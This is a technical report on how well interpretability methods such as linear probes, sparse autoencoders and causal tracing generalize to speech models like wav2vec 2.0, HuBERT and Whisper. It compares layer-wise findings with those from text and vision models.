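# How well interpretability methods generalize across modalities: evidence from speech models

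## What does it take to compare interpretability findings across speech, images and text?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned, and how it gets from an input to an output, by examining the numbers inside it. A network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which produces vectors of numbers called activations. Most methods for reading activations grew out of work on two modalities (kinds of input data), images and text. Speech technology has lagged behind computer vision and language processing in interpretability, according to *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* (2025), a tutorial at the Interspeech conference.

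That imbalance makes general statements about neural networks hard to check. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), most work in the field covers three families of models: convolutional image classifiers, BERT-style text models, which fill in hidden words, and GPT-style text models, which predict the next word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that early studies of vision and language models came from different research communities, even where the questions were related. A well-known finding may therefore hold for neural networks in general, or only for the family in which it was first made. Testing it on speech models is one way to find out, since their input is continuous like an image and carries language like text. In this report, a finding is modality-general if it holds in speech, vision and text models under comparable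 tests.

### From sound to frames

A computer receives sound as a waveform, a long list of air-pressure measurements. The speech models below use 16,000 measurements per second. Some models read this list directly. Others start from a mel spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. To make one, a program slides a short window along the waveform and records how much energy falls into each of several dozen frequency bands. The bands are narrow for low frequencies and wide for high ones, roughly as in human hearing. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, uses 80 bands and a 25-millisecond window that moves 10 milliseconds at a time (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022).

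A spectrogram looks like an image, but one axis is time and the other is frequency. A cat moved to the upper left of a photograph is still a cat, whereas a vowel moved up in frequency may become a different vowel or sound like a different speaker. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) gives this difference between the axes as one reason why explanation methods from vision need to be studied separately on audio.

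Whether a speech model takes raw audio or a spectrogram as input, its first layers compress that input into frames. A frame is one time step in the model's internal sequence and usually covers 20 milliseconds of sound. In wav2vec 2.0, a model from Facebook AI, seven convolutional layers produce one vector for every 320 audio measurements, or about 50 vectors per second. Whisper starts from 100 spectrogram columns per second, and a convolution that moves two columns at a time halves that to 50.

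A word that lasts 0.4 seconds takes up 6,400 measurements and 20 frames. A text model often receives the same word as one or two tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Ten seconds of speech at that pace would contain 25 words and take up 500 frames, compared with perhaps 25 to 50 text tokens. The frames also come at fixed intervals, regardless of where words begin and end, much like the fixed grid of square patches into which many vision models cut an image.

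*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) lists three problems with training a speech model without transcripts: each recording contains many sound units, there is no dictionary of units to start from, and the units vary in length with no marked boundaries. A phone is a single speech sound, such as the [b] in "bat", and a phoneme is a class of phones that a language treats as the same. A text model gets its units from the tokenizer before training begins, whereas a speech model must learn any phone-like units on its own.

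### Four speech models

Most of the evidence on speech comes from four models. Three of them, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, are self-supervised, which means they learn from unlabelled audio by predicting parts that are hidden during training. All three are encoders, so they only turn the input into a sequence of internal vectors.

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, hide about 49% of the frames, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. For each hidden frame the model has to pick the right answer out of 101 candidates. The other 100 come from hidden frames elsewhere in the same recording, and all candidates are discrete codes from a codebook that the model learns along the way. If $c_t$ is the model's output at the hidden frame and $q_t$ the true code, training minimizes

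$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the sum runs over all 101 candidates, and $\kappa$ is a constant (0.1). The wrong candidates usually share a speaker and a room with the right one, so knowing who is speaking presumably does little to solve the task.

HuBERT keeps nearly the same architecture but changes what the model learns to predict. Hsu and colleagues first use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the frames of the training audio into 100 clusters based on hand-designed acoustic measurements. The model then learns to predict the cluster labels of hidden frames. The labels can match phonetic categories poorly as long as they are consistent. In the next round, Hsu and colleagues cluster the trained model's activations into 500 groups and train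 again on the new labels.

*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) makes HuBERT's training task harder by mixing noise or a second voice into some recordings, over less than half of their length. The model must still predict the labels of the original recording, so it has to distinguish the main speaker from the added sound.

Whisper differs from all of these because it learns from text. Its encoder processes the spectrogram, and its decoder generates the transcript token by token using the encoder's output. Radford and colleagues trained it on transcribed audio from the internet to transcribe speech, translate it into English and identify the language.

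| Model | Input | What training asks for | Training audio | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | waveform | pick the true code of a hidden frame | 960 or 53,200 hours, unlabelled | one vector per frame |
| HuBERT | waveform | predict the cluster label of a hidden frame | 960 or 60,000 hours, unlabelled | one vector per frame |
| WavLM | waveform, partly with noise or a second voice | predict the cluster label of the original speech | up to 94,000 hours, unlabelled | one vector per frame |
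| Whisper | mel spectrogram | write the transcript or translation | 680,000 hours with transcripts | text, by way of one vector per frame |

### Three families of methods

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's frozen activations to test whether a property can be read from them, such as whether a word is a noun or an audio frame belongs to a vowel. High accuracy on new examples shows that the property is readable, but not that the network uses it. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they observed that a network's classes become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. But the method developed mostly in language research. Barez and colleagues trace its popularity largely to studies of syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, and Belinkov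 (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes it as one of the prominent ways to analyse language models.

Feature visualization shows what a unit in a network responds to, either by collecting the natural inputs that activate it most or by synthesizing an input that activates it strongly. The method came from computer vision. Barez and colleagues start its history with Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 found edge detectors in the early layers of the image classifier AlexNet and more complex patterns in later layers. The method relies on people being able to take in a picture at a glance, whereas a sound has to be played, and a synthesized sound may not resemble anything the listener can name.

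A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Given an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $z$ has many more entries than $h$, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets many or most of them to zero. Training pushes $\hat h$ to match $h$ while keeping $z$ sparse. Each entry of $z$, together with its dictionary vector, is a sparse feature, and researchers guess its meaning from the inputs on which it is strongest. Barez and colleagues point out that SAEs build on decades of sparse coding research. As an interpretability tool, though, they came up in work on text models and moved from there to images and audio, according to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse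 AutoEncoders* (2026).

The reason for wanting such a dictionary is that single neurons are often hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call a unit like this polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing monosemantic. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions. (A direction is a vector in activation space along which one property varies.)

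For example, a network can represent three features in a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, at strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and clipping negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If two are present at strength 1, the projection for each is 0.5, half the correct value. The scheme therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one input.

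*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses that superposition and polysemanticity are different. Superposition is about how features fit into activation space, polysemanticity is about what a neuron responds to, and superposition may cause some polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), report both clean and polysemantic neurons in real networks, often in the same layer. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, whereas in text transformers, neurons in the first feed-forward layer are already extremely polysemantic. They attribute this difference to sparsity, since edges appear in nearly every picture and floppy ears in few, while in text even the low-level features are rare. It isn't obvious what this predicts for speech, because a given word is rare but every voiced frame has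 some pitch and some loudness.

### Running, being right, and agreeing

The claim that a method "works on speech" could mean that it can be run on a speech model, that it gives valid results there, or that it gives the same results there as in other modalities, and these need very different evidence.

Interpretability methods are easy to run across modalities, because researchers can train a probe or an SAE on any network that produces vectors. *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2022) used one method to score the importance of input features in image, text and audio classifiers. *AudioSAE* (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper and HuBERT. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer and colleagues, 2025) adapted techniques from language-model research to analyse speech recognisers.

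Automatic feature labels can be less valid for audio than for text. *AudioSAE* labelled its sparse features by giving the clips on which each feature fires to an audio captioning model. If a feature detects the vowel "A", its clips are short snatches of many people producing that vowel, and the captioning model may well describe them as a conversation between several speakers. The label would be wrong even though the SAE may have found a good vowel detector. Text rarely has this problem, because the words around a token show how it is used. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deals with a related difficulty by labelling features from text, from one-second clips of speech, or from both, depending on where in the sequence the features fire.

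In vision, researchers often blank out part of an image to find which region a classifier relied on. The same test is harder to interpret in many speech models because they were trained with SpecAugment, a popular technique that sets random blocks of the spectrogram to zero. These models have learned a response to blank patches, so blanking out part of the input may do more than remove information.

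For agreement across modalities, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, have an instructive test, since they put text and speech into the same model. SpiritLM is a version of the text model Llama 2 with further training on speech, which it receives as discrete tokens from HuBERT. The researchers used causal tracing, a method from text research that locates where a model retrieves a fact. It takes three runs:

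1. The model completes "The capital of Italy is", and the researchers store its activations.
2. They add noise to the tokens for "Italy", and the probability of "Rome" falls.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the stored activation of one component. The indirect effect of that component is the probability of "Rome" in this run minus its probability in the noisy run.

With text input, SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like plain Llama 2, with strong effects around the subject of the sentence. With synthesized speech, the effect was much weaker and more spread out, though some of it remained near the subject. Modica and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model uses different mechanisms for speech and text. The weak signal could come from noise in the set-up or from the mapping between speech tokens and text tokens, and they also suspect a remaining gap between how the model represents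 the two. The number of speech tokens per word may also contribute. A spoken "Italy" covers many tokens, so if each run restores one of them, it restores only a small part of the word. The method can be run on speech, but until its validity there is established, the difference between the speech and text results is hard to interpret.

The same distinction applies to broader claims. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, conclude that methods from language models extend to models of images and text "with moderate adjustments". This is mainly a claim about whether the methods can be run. Lin and colleagues ask separately whether the methods "yield similar insights", and add that meaningful insights often require carefully tailored adaptations. Some of the findings they collect do differ between modalities. For example,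 causal tracing locates factual recall in the middle layers of language models, but in image generators it finds visual concepts such as style spread across the layers of the network that generates the image. The survey hardly covers speech, so it offers little support for any of the three claims about speech.

### What else differs besides the modality

If a probe finds one pattern in HuBERT and another in an image classifier, the difference between audio and images is only one possible explanation.

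- Architecture. Many classic vision results come from purely convolutional networks. The four speech models put transformer layers on top of a few convolutions, and Whisper adds a decoder.
- Training objective. An image classifier learns from human labels, GPT from the next word, wav2vec 2.0 from telling frames apart. The objective can also be the wrong suspect. The reading list by de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues for the Interspeech tutorial includes a 2025 paper by Huo and Dunbar whose title attributes the differences between HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT's repeated re-clustering instead.
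- Model size and training data. The base version of wav2vec 2.0 has 95 million parameters and the largest Whisper 1.55 billion, while researchers have run SAEs on far larger text models. HuBERT learned from audiobooks, which have one speaker at a time, so a fact about HuBERT could be a fact about audiobooks.
- The labels available to the analyst. Researchers can only probe for what somebody has annotated. Speech corpora come with phones and speakers, image collections with objects, text corpora with syntax. If speech models look phonetic and image models look object-centred, some of that is down to the annotators.

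These confounds weaken negative results more than positive ones. If a finding appears in an image classifier, a text transformer and HuBERT, the differences between the models strengthen the evidence that it generalizes, because it held despite all of them. If it doesn't appear in HuBERT, any of those differences could be the reason. Attributing the failure to sound therefore requires matched models, and a later section covers those controlled experiments. Even when a finding appears in all three models, the method might produce the same result on anything. Researchers can check for this by running the method on a network with random weights, or on labels that carry no information, and seeing whether the result disappears.

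Comparing findings also requires a definition of "the same finding". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another. The two can do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the network's weight or activation space. Trott tested timing and depth on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of the text model Pythia with nine random initializations each. The heads emerged at much the same time in all of these models, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their depth varied considerably more.

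If a mechanism's position varies between text models that share a design and a training set, we shouldn't require it to be in the same layer in speech and vision models. It must at least do the same job in both, and anyone making a stronger claim of generality should specify the kind of correspondence they mean. For example, polysemantic neurons exist in both image and text models but follow different patterns across layers, so "networks have polysemantic neurons" is a much better candidate for a finding that holds across modalities than "polysemantic neurons gather in late layers".

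Good evidence that a finding holds across modalities would come from applying the same definition and an equivalent test to speech, images and text, after checking in each that the test detects a known property and finds nothing in a control. The comparison would cover several architectures and training objectives per modality. It would also allow for units of different length, for instance by pooling the 20 frames of a spoken word before comparing them with its single text token. To attribute a difference to sound itself, researchers would also have to train the same architecture with the same objective on each modality, more than once, to measure how much runs on the same data differ.

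## What do probes find in each layer of a speech model?

The base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have 12 transformer layers after their convolutional layers, and the large versions have 24. Each layer produces a vector for every frame, so researchers can measure how easily pitch, phones, words or the speaker's identity can be read from each layer. Plotting the scores against depth gives one curve per property. When researchers say that the "early" or "late" layers of a speech model contain a property, they usually mean that its curve peaks there.

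### Linear probes and canonical correlation

A linear probe for a property with $k$ possible values computes

$$P(h) = Wh + b$$

where $h$ is an activation with $d$ numbers, $W$ is a $k \times d$ matrix and $b$ holds $k$ further numbers. The result is one score per value, and the highest score is the probe's answer. Researchers fit only $W$ and $b$. With 39 phones and the 768-number activations of a base model, the probe has 29,991 adjustable numbers. For a property of a whole recording, such as the speaker's gender, they usually average the activations over all frames first.

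Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares activations with any second set of vectors, such as spectrogram columns or word vectors from a text model. Given many pairs of an activation $X$ and a comparison vector $Y$, it looks for one weighted sum of each such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

$$v_1, w_1 = \arg\max_{v,w}\ \mathrm{corr}(v^\top X,\ w^\top Y)$$

It then searches for further pairs $v_i, w_i$, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it runs out of dimensions in the smaller of the two vectors. Each pair has a correlation $\rho_i$. The speech studies below use a weighted mean of these,

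$$\text{CCA similarity} = \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

where the weight $\alpha_i$ is larger for directions that account for more of the input. The maximum is 1. To use CCA with phone labels, researchers turn each label into a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the question becomes much the same as the one a linear probe asks.

Both measures detect only what a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation can recover. Suppose one number is loudness plus pitch and another is pitch alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives loudness, so both measures would detect it fully. If the first number were instead loudness times pitch, no weighted sum would recover loudness exactly, and both measures would understate what the layer contains.

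### The first maps of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT

The usual account of what each layer of a speech model encodes comes from three studies by one group. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) ran audiobook recordings through wav2vec 2.0 and compared each layer with spectrogram features, phones, words and word meaning. They represented meaning with GloVe vectors, which are close together for words that occur in similar contexts in written text. They compared layers with phone and word labels using mutual information, which measures how much knowing an activation's cluster narrows down its label.

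In the 12-layer model, similarity to the spectrogram is highest around the last convolutions and the first transformer layers. Phones are most readable in layers 6 and 7, and meaning in layers 7 and 8. In the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours, word identity plateaus from layer 12 to 18, and meaning peaks in layers 14 to 16. Phones peak at layer 11 and again around layers 18 and 19, with a dip between them. A 24-layer model trained on only 960 hours lacks the dip, so Pasad and colleagues attribute it to the larger training set rather than the model's size.

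The curves come down again after the middle of the network. The activations drift away from the output of the convolutions for several layers and then move back towards it, though the last two layers often break this trend. A plausible reason for the return is that wav2vec 2.0 is trained to pick codes that come from the convolutions' output, so its upper layers need to produce something close to local sound. When the model is fine-tuned to transcribe speech, the final layers no longer move back towards that output, and they encode word identity better.

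Probe accuracy can fall across layers even when the information is still present. Self-attention moves information between frames, so a phone may stop being readable from its own frames but remain readable from others.

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-supervised Speech Models*, extended the comparison to 11 models. In wav2vec 2.0 and other models trained to recover local features, phone and word information peaks at intermediate layers and drops towards the top. In HuBERT and WavLM, which predict cluster labels from an intermediate transformer layer, this information peaks at higher layers and drops less. A randomly initialized network showed little change from layer to layer, which suggests that training produces these patterns. FaST-VGS was trained only to match speech with images, not to recover local features, but its pattern resembles wav2vec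 2.0's, possibly because it started from wav2vec 2.0's weights.

The third study looked more closely at words. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, took 364,000 spoken words, averaged the frames of each, and used CCA to compare the result with three kinds of vector:

- Pronunciation, from embeddings of written words that a separate model had learned to match with their spoken forms.
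- Syntax, as the share of a word's uses that fall under each part of speech. "Light" is 0.52 noun and 0.41 adjective.
- Meaning, as the share that falls under each of 41 broad sense categories. "Family" is 0.96 a noun for a group.

In all ten models tested, probe performance peaks in lower layers for pronunciation than for syntax and meaning. In the 12-layer models, syntax and meaning peak in the same layers. In the larger models, the peak is more pronounced for meaning than for syntax.

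For wav2vec 2.0, this study places the peaks in layers 5 to 7 of 12 and layers 8 to 11 of 24. In the 24-layer model, that is earlier than the 2021 result, where meaning peaked in layers 14 to 16. The measures differ, since GloVe captures fine-grained similarity and the sense categories are coarse. Where a property peaks therefore depends on how it is measured, and a gap of a few layers between two studies may be weak evidence about the models. The syntax vectors are also limited evidence, because "light" gets the same vector in every sentence. A high correlation could come from recognising the word without analysing the sentence around it.

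### What moves the peak

In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) varied the training set-up while holding other things fixed. They trained six models on the same 831 hours of Dutch: two each of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT after its first round of training, and HuBERT after the second round with re-clustered labels. They measured nine properties, from acoustics to syntax. To test syntax in context, they trained a linear map to make distances between word vectors match distances in the sentence's grammatical tree, then rebuilt the tree from the mapped distances.

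In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, information about acoustics peaks first, followed by phones and then syllables, and most word-level and syntactic information then peaks together in layer 7. In second-round HuBERT, the version most people use, phones, syllables and word forms remain decodable up to the final layers, while meaning and syntax peak before those layers and then decline. This partly reverses the usual order from sound to meaning.

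First-round HuBERT already predicts cluster labels but has a curve like wav2vec 2.0's, so the re-clustering, rather than the switch to predicting labels, seems to reshape HuBERT. Clark, Cevoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions*, found a related effect in a HuBERT variant that processes its middle layers at a coarser time scale and applies an extra training loss there. Word information in this variant peaks twice, in the middle and near the end. Both peaks remain in a version without the coarser frames, but the earlier one disappears in a version without the extra loss. The depth at which words become readable therefore depends heavily on which layers are trained to predict labels, and a layer's number alone is a poor guide to the speech information it contains.

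### When phonemes and prosody become readable

All the curves so far come from models late in training or after it. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on 960 hours of audiobooks, then probed every layer at checkpoints from 100 to 650,000 training steps. Prosody covers the pitch, stress and rhythm of speech. For HuBERT, the 650,000 steps combine 250,000 in the first round of training with 400,000 in the second, which starts again from newly initialized weights.

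| Property | Score early in training | Score at 650,000 steps (HuBERT / wav2vec 2.0) | Best layer at the end (HuBERT / wav2vec 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pitch | about 0.82 by 10,000 steps | 0.89 / 0.92 | 1 / 1 |
| Pitch relative to the speaker's range | about 0.74 at 100 steps | 0.85–0.86 in both | 7 / 5 |
| Boundaries between phones | 0.65–0.68 at 100 steps | 0.76 / 0.79 | 4 / 1 |
| Position of word stress | 0.60 / 0.58 at 100 steps | 0.865 / 0.88 | 7 / 8 |
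| Phoneme identity (38 classes) | about 0.18 at 100 steps | 0.76 / 0.83 | 9 / 8 |

The score for absolute pitch is the share of variance the probe explains. The others are F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

Phone boundaries, which aren't prosodic, are readable almost from the start of training, whereas phoneme identity takes most of training to build up. One could have expected prosody to come first, since human infants arguably pick it up before the phonemes of their language. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the order instead follows distance from the acoustic surface, with features that show directly in the sound coming first, regardless of their linguistic category. The evidence is good for phonemes and pitch but thinner for stress, where the data consist of 600 clips totaling 4.6 minutes. Tanibata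 and colleagues acknowledge that phoneme identity also had more room to improve, with 38 classes and a low starting score. After 100 steps a model has learned very little, so early success on boundaries mostly reflects how visible they are in the audio.

Their comparison of HuBERT's two training rounds is cleaner because only the labels differ, while the architecture, loss and number of steps are the same. After 250,000 steps of each round, phonemes are most readable in layer 5 for the first round and layer 9 for the second. The probes in this study had a hidden layer of 256 units, so they could in principle have computed some of the phoneme information themselves, but purely linear probes gave the same best layers.

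### Attributes in Whisper's encoder

Whisper, by contrast, learns from transcripts. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on the 32 encoder layers of Whisper-large-v3, using each recording's activations averaged over time.

| Attribute | Training examples | Test examples | Best accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 2,000 | 500 | 94.6% | 25 |
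| Clean or noisy recording | the two development sets of LibriSpeech | the two matching test sets | 90.0% | 27 |
| Accent (four kinds) | 2,400 | 337 | 97.0% | 22 |

Probe accuracy for gender starts at 55.5% at layer 0, so gender is far easier to read from the deeper layers. With 500 test clips, sampling error alone is about two points in either direction, so neighbouring layers may be just as good as layer 25. Qwen2-Audio, a language model that uses the same encoder, reached only 87.8% when the researchers asked it for the speaker's gender in words.

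The other two results need more caution. The probe learned to distinguish the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, from a harder part called "other", but a recording can be hard because of an unusual voice or accent as well as noise. For accents, the paper's main text reports 97.0% at layer 22, while its appendix gives much lower figures of 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. A rise and fall that large within five layers would be strange. The appendix scores for each accent also move in steps of two points, as they would with 50 test clips per accent, so the two sets of figures may come from different tests. The 97.0% figure is therefore not reliable, though both sets are far above the 25% that guessing would give.

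Word meaning becomes easier to decode through to the last layer of Whisper's encoder. Glazer and colleagues synthesized words from categories such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained probes to tell two categories apart. Average accuracy peaked at 85.6% in the last encoder layer. By contrast, wav2vec 2.0 loses word meaning well before its last layer. The difference fits the models' training tasks, because the last layer of Whisper's encoder feeds a decoder that produces text.

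### Do late layers discard the speaker?

Some results support the common summary that speech models encode sound and voice in early layers and language in later ones, losing information about the speaker along the way. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) found that accuracy on speaker identity rises to an intermediate layer and then falls in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec, another self-supervised model. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) reported that the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec are worse for telling speakers apart than those of untrained networks.

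In larger models, speaker identity is not always easiest to read in the early layers. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, probed 11 models using 212,400 training recordings from a collection with 1,327 speakers. In all six 12-layer models, speaker identity was easiest to read between layer 0 (the output of the convolutions) and layer 3. In the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0, it was easiest to read at layer 19, where the probe reached 96.0% accuracy on validation data. In several other large models, probe accuracy for speaker identity peaked early, dipped in the middle layers and recovered in later ones. Gender was easy to read at every layer in all 11 models. Speaking rate was easiest to read in late layers, at layers 8 to 11 in the 12-layer models and at the last layer in three of the larger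 ones.

Differences between the probes may explain part of the disagreement. The study on orthogonality classified single frames, whereas Chiu and colleagues averaged each recording over time and used a probe with a hidden layer of 500 units. Averaging can combine weak information about the speaker from hundreds of frames, so a probe could identify the speaker from a late layer's average over a whole recording even if no single frame contained enough information to do so.

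The general statement that late layers discard the speaker is therefore false, though it describes some models quite well. Late layers of wav2vec 2.0 lose much of the speaker at the level of frames, large models often keep or recover it at the level of recordings, and gender survives nearly everywhere, including deep in Whisper. (A later section returns to speaker gender in Jasper, an older convolutional speech recogniser.)

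### The progressions in text and images

For text, the standard reference is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). It probed BERT and found that parts of speech were most readable in the lowest layers, followed in higher layers by sentence structure, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). The title refers to older language-processing software, which ran its stages in roughly this order. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) summarises related evidence that errors of grammatical form usually raise a model's surprise in earlier layers than errors of meaning do, and that violations of common sense often don't raise it at any intermediate layer.

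Recent re-examinations reach more cautious conclusions. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) used geometric methods and only partly confirmed that large language models encode syntax in earlier layers than meaning. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) found a similar pattern across the layers of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama without training any probes. In the early layers, token vectors that repel others very often belong to function words such as "the" or "of", and this association weakens in deeper layers. But the distinction between function words and content words is a weak proxy for syntax, and the evidence that late layers encode meaning is only suggestive.

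In the classic study of image models, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) took an eight-layer classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs and projected each unit's nine strongest responses back to pixels. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and edges, in layer 3 to textures such as mesh, in layer 4 to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and in layer 5 to whole objects such as keyboards.

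The design of a convolutional network favours a progression from simple features to objects, since its early units receive only a small patch of the image. In vision transformers, attention covers the whole image from the first layer, but *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found much the same order in four of them by automatically matching neurons with words. Colours dominate the first layer (19 neurons in one model were labelled "green") and are almost absent from the last, where objects, animals and plants are more common. Speech transformers also attend to the whole recording from their first transformer layer, so they too must learn their progression, at least in the layers after the convolutions.

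*From Edges to Depth* (2026) is the closest match to the speech studies because it trained probes on each layer of a 12-layer vision transformer, rather than using neuron labels or pixel projections. The probes detected object boundaries best at layer 5 and estimated distance from the camera best at layer 8. They did worse on both at layer 12, where precision on boundaries fell from 0.833 to 0.617.

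### What carries over

In speech, text and vision models, properties that depend on a small piece of the input tend to peak in earlier layers than properties that depend on more of it. Absolute pitch peaks before phonemes in speech models, boundaries before depth in vision models, and parts of speech before coreference in text models. The amount of context a property needs seems to describe this order better than how abstract the property is. In the Dutch speech models, word form, meaning and grammar mostly peak together even though they differ a lot in abstraction, and de Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that time scale may be the main factor. The results on phonemes and prosody fit either account, because phoneme identity is both more abstract than pitch and more dependent on neighbouring sounds. Second-round HuBERT fits neither, because its phones peak after its syntax.

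The order of learning is similar too, at least in speech and vision. Zeiler and Fergus saw the lower layers of their image classifier settle within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50. In the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT models, acoustic information reached its maximum first and syntactic information last.

Across modalities, the last layer often performs worse than an earlier one. *Listening at the Right Layer*, a 2026 study of many kinds of audio encoder, found that using the final layer instead of a better one lowers performance by at least 10 points in about half of the combinations of encoder and task, and by 24 to 38 points in the worst cases. In language models, *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer outperforms the last on nearly every task, with average gains between 2% and 16%. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang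 and colleagues (2025) report that the best general-purpose features of their vision model are also in intermediate layers. The best layer depends on the training goal, however. In *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a comparison of video and multimodal models, two models trained specifically to produce embeddings (vectors for use in other tasks) did best at or near their last layer.

The information in the top layers varies greatly between models. In an image classifier they hold object categories, in wav2vec 2.0 something closer to local sound, in HuBERT phones and word forms, and in Whisper's encoder word meaning. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ from each other here about as much as either differs from a vision model, so the generalization that late layers are the most abstract does not hold even among speech models.

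Speech models don't separate syntax from meaning by layer as clearly as text models do. In BERT, different kinds of linguistic structure have different best layers, while in 12-layer speech models the same layers are best for nearly everything at the word level. Pasad and colleagues suggest that speech models use most of their layers to work out sounds, whereas a text model receives pieces of words as input and can use all its layers for the rest of language. If so, deeper speech models should separate syntax from meaning more, and the sharper peak for meaning in 24-layer models suggests that they do. The comparison is uneven, though, because the BERT study labelled words in their sentences, while the study of 24-layer speech models used one fixed vector per word.

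## When can a probe's result on speech be trusted?

A linear probe can read the speaker's gender from Whisper's encoder with 94.6% accuracy, and the layer curves for phones, words and meaning are mostly based on similar probe scores. Research on text models has produced two standard objections to drawing conclusions from such scores. First, a probe has its own parameters and labelled training data, so it may have learned the task itself, with the network supplying little more than a copy of the input. Second, the network may represent a property without using it. Belinkov attributes the second problem to the probing procedure, in which researchers train the network on one task and the probe on another, and the probe's score doesn't depend on how the network performs its own task.

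### Control tasks and the dispute over them

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for the first objection. They worked with ELMo, an early text model with two contextual layers, and with probes for parts of speech. For the test, they draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and give it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be a preposition. They call this a control task. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and memorizing its label. The selectivity of a probe is

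$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Suppose a test text has 1,000 words, of which 950 also occur in the training text. A lookup table that stores one control tag per word would get those 950 right, plus perhaps 5 of the other 50 by guessing, an accuracy of 95.5%. Probe A gets 970 real tags and 700 control tags right, so its selectivity is 97 − 70 = 27 points. Probe B gets 972 and 930 right, so its selectivity is 97.2 − 93 = 4.2 points. B is slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it memorizes almost as well as the lookup table, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network.

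The actual results look much like this. (The control accuracies in the last two rows follow from the other two columns.)

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
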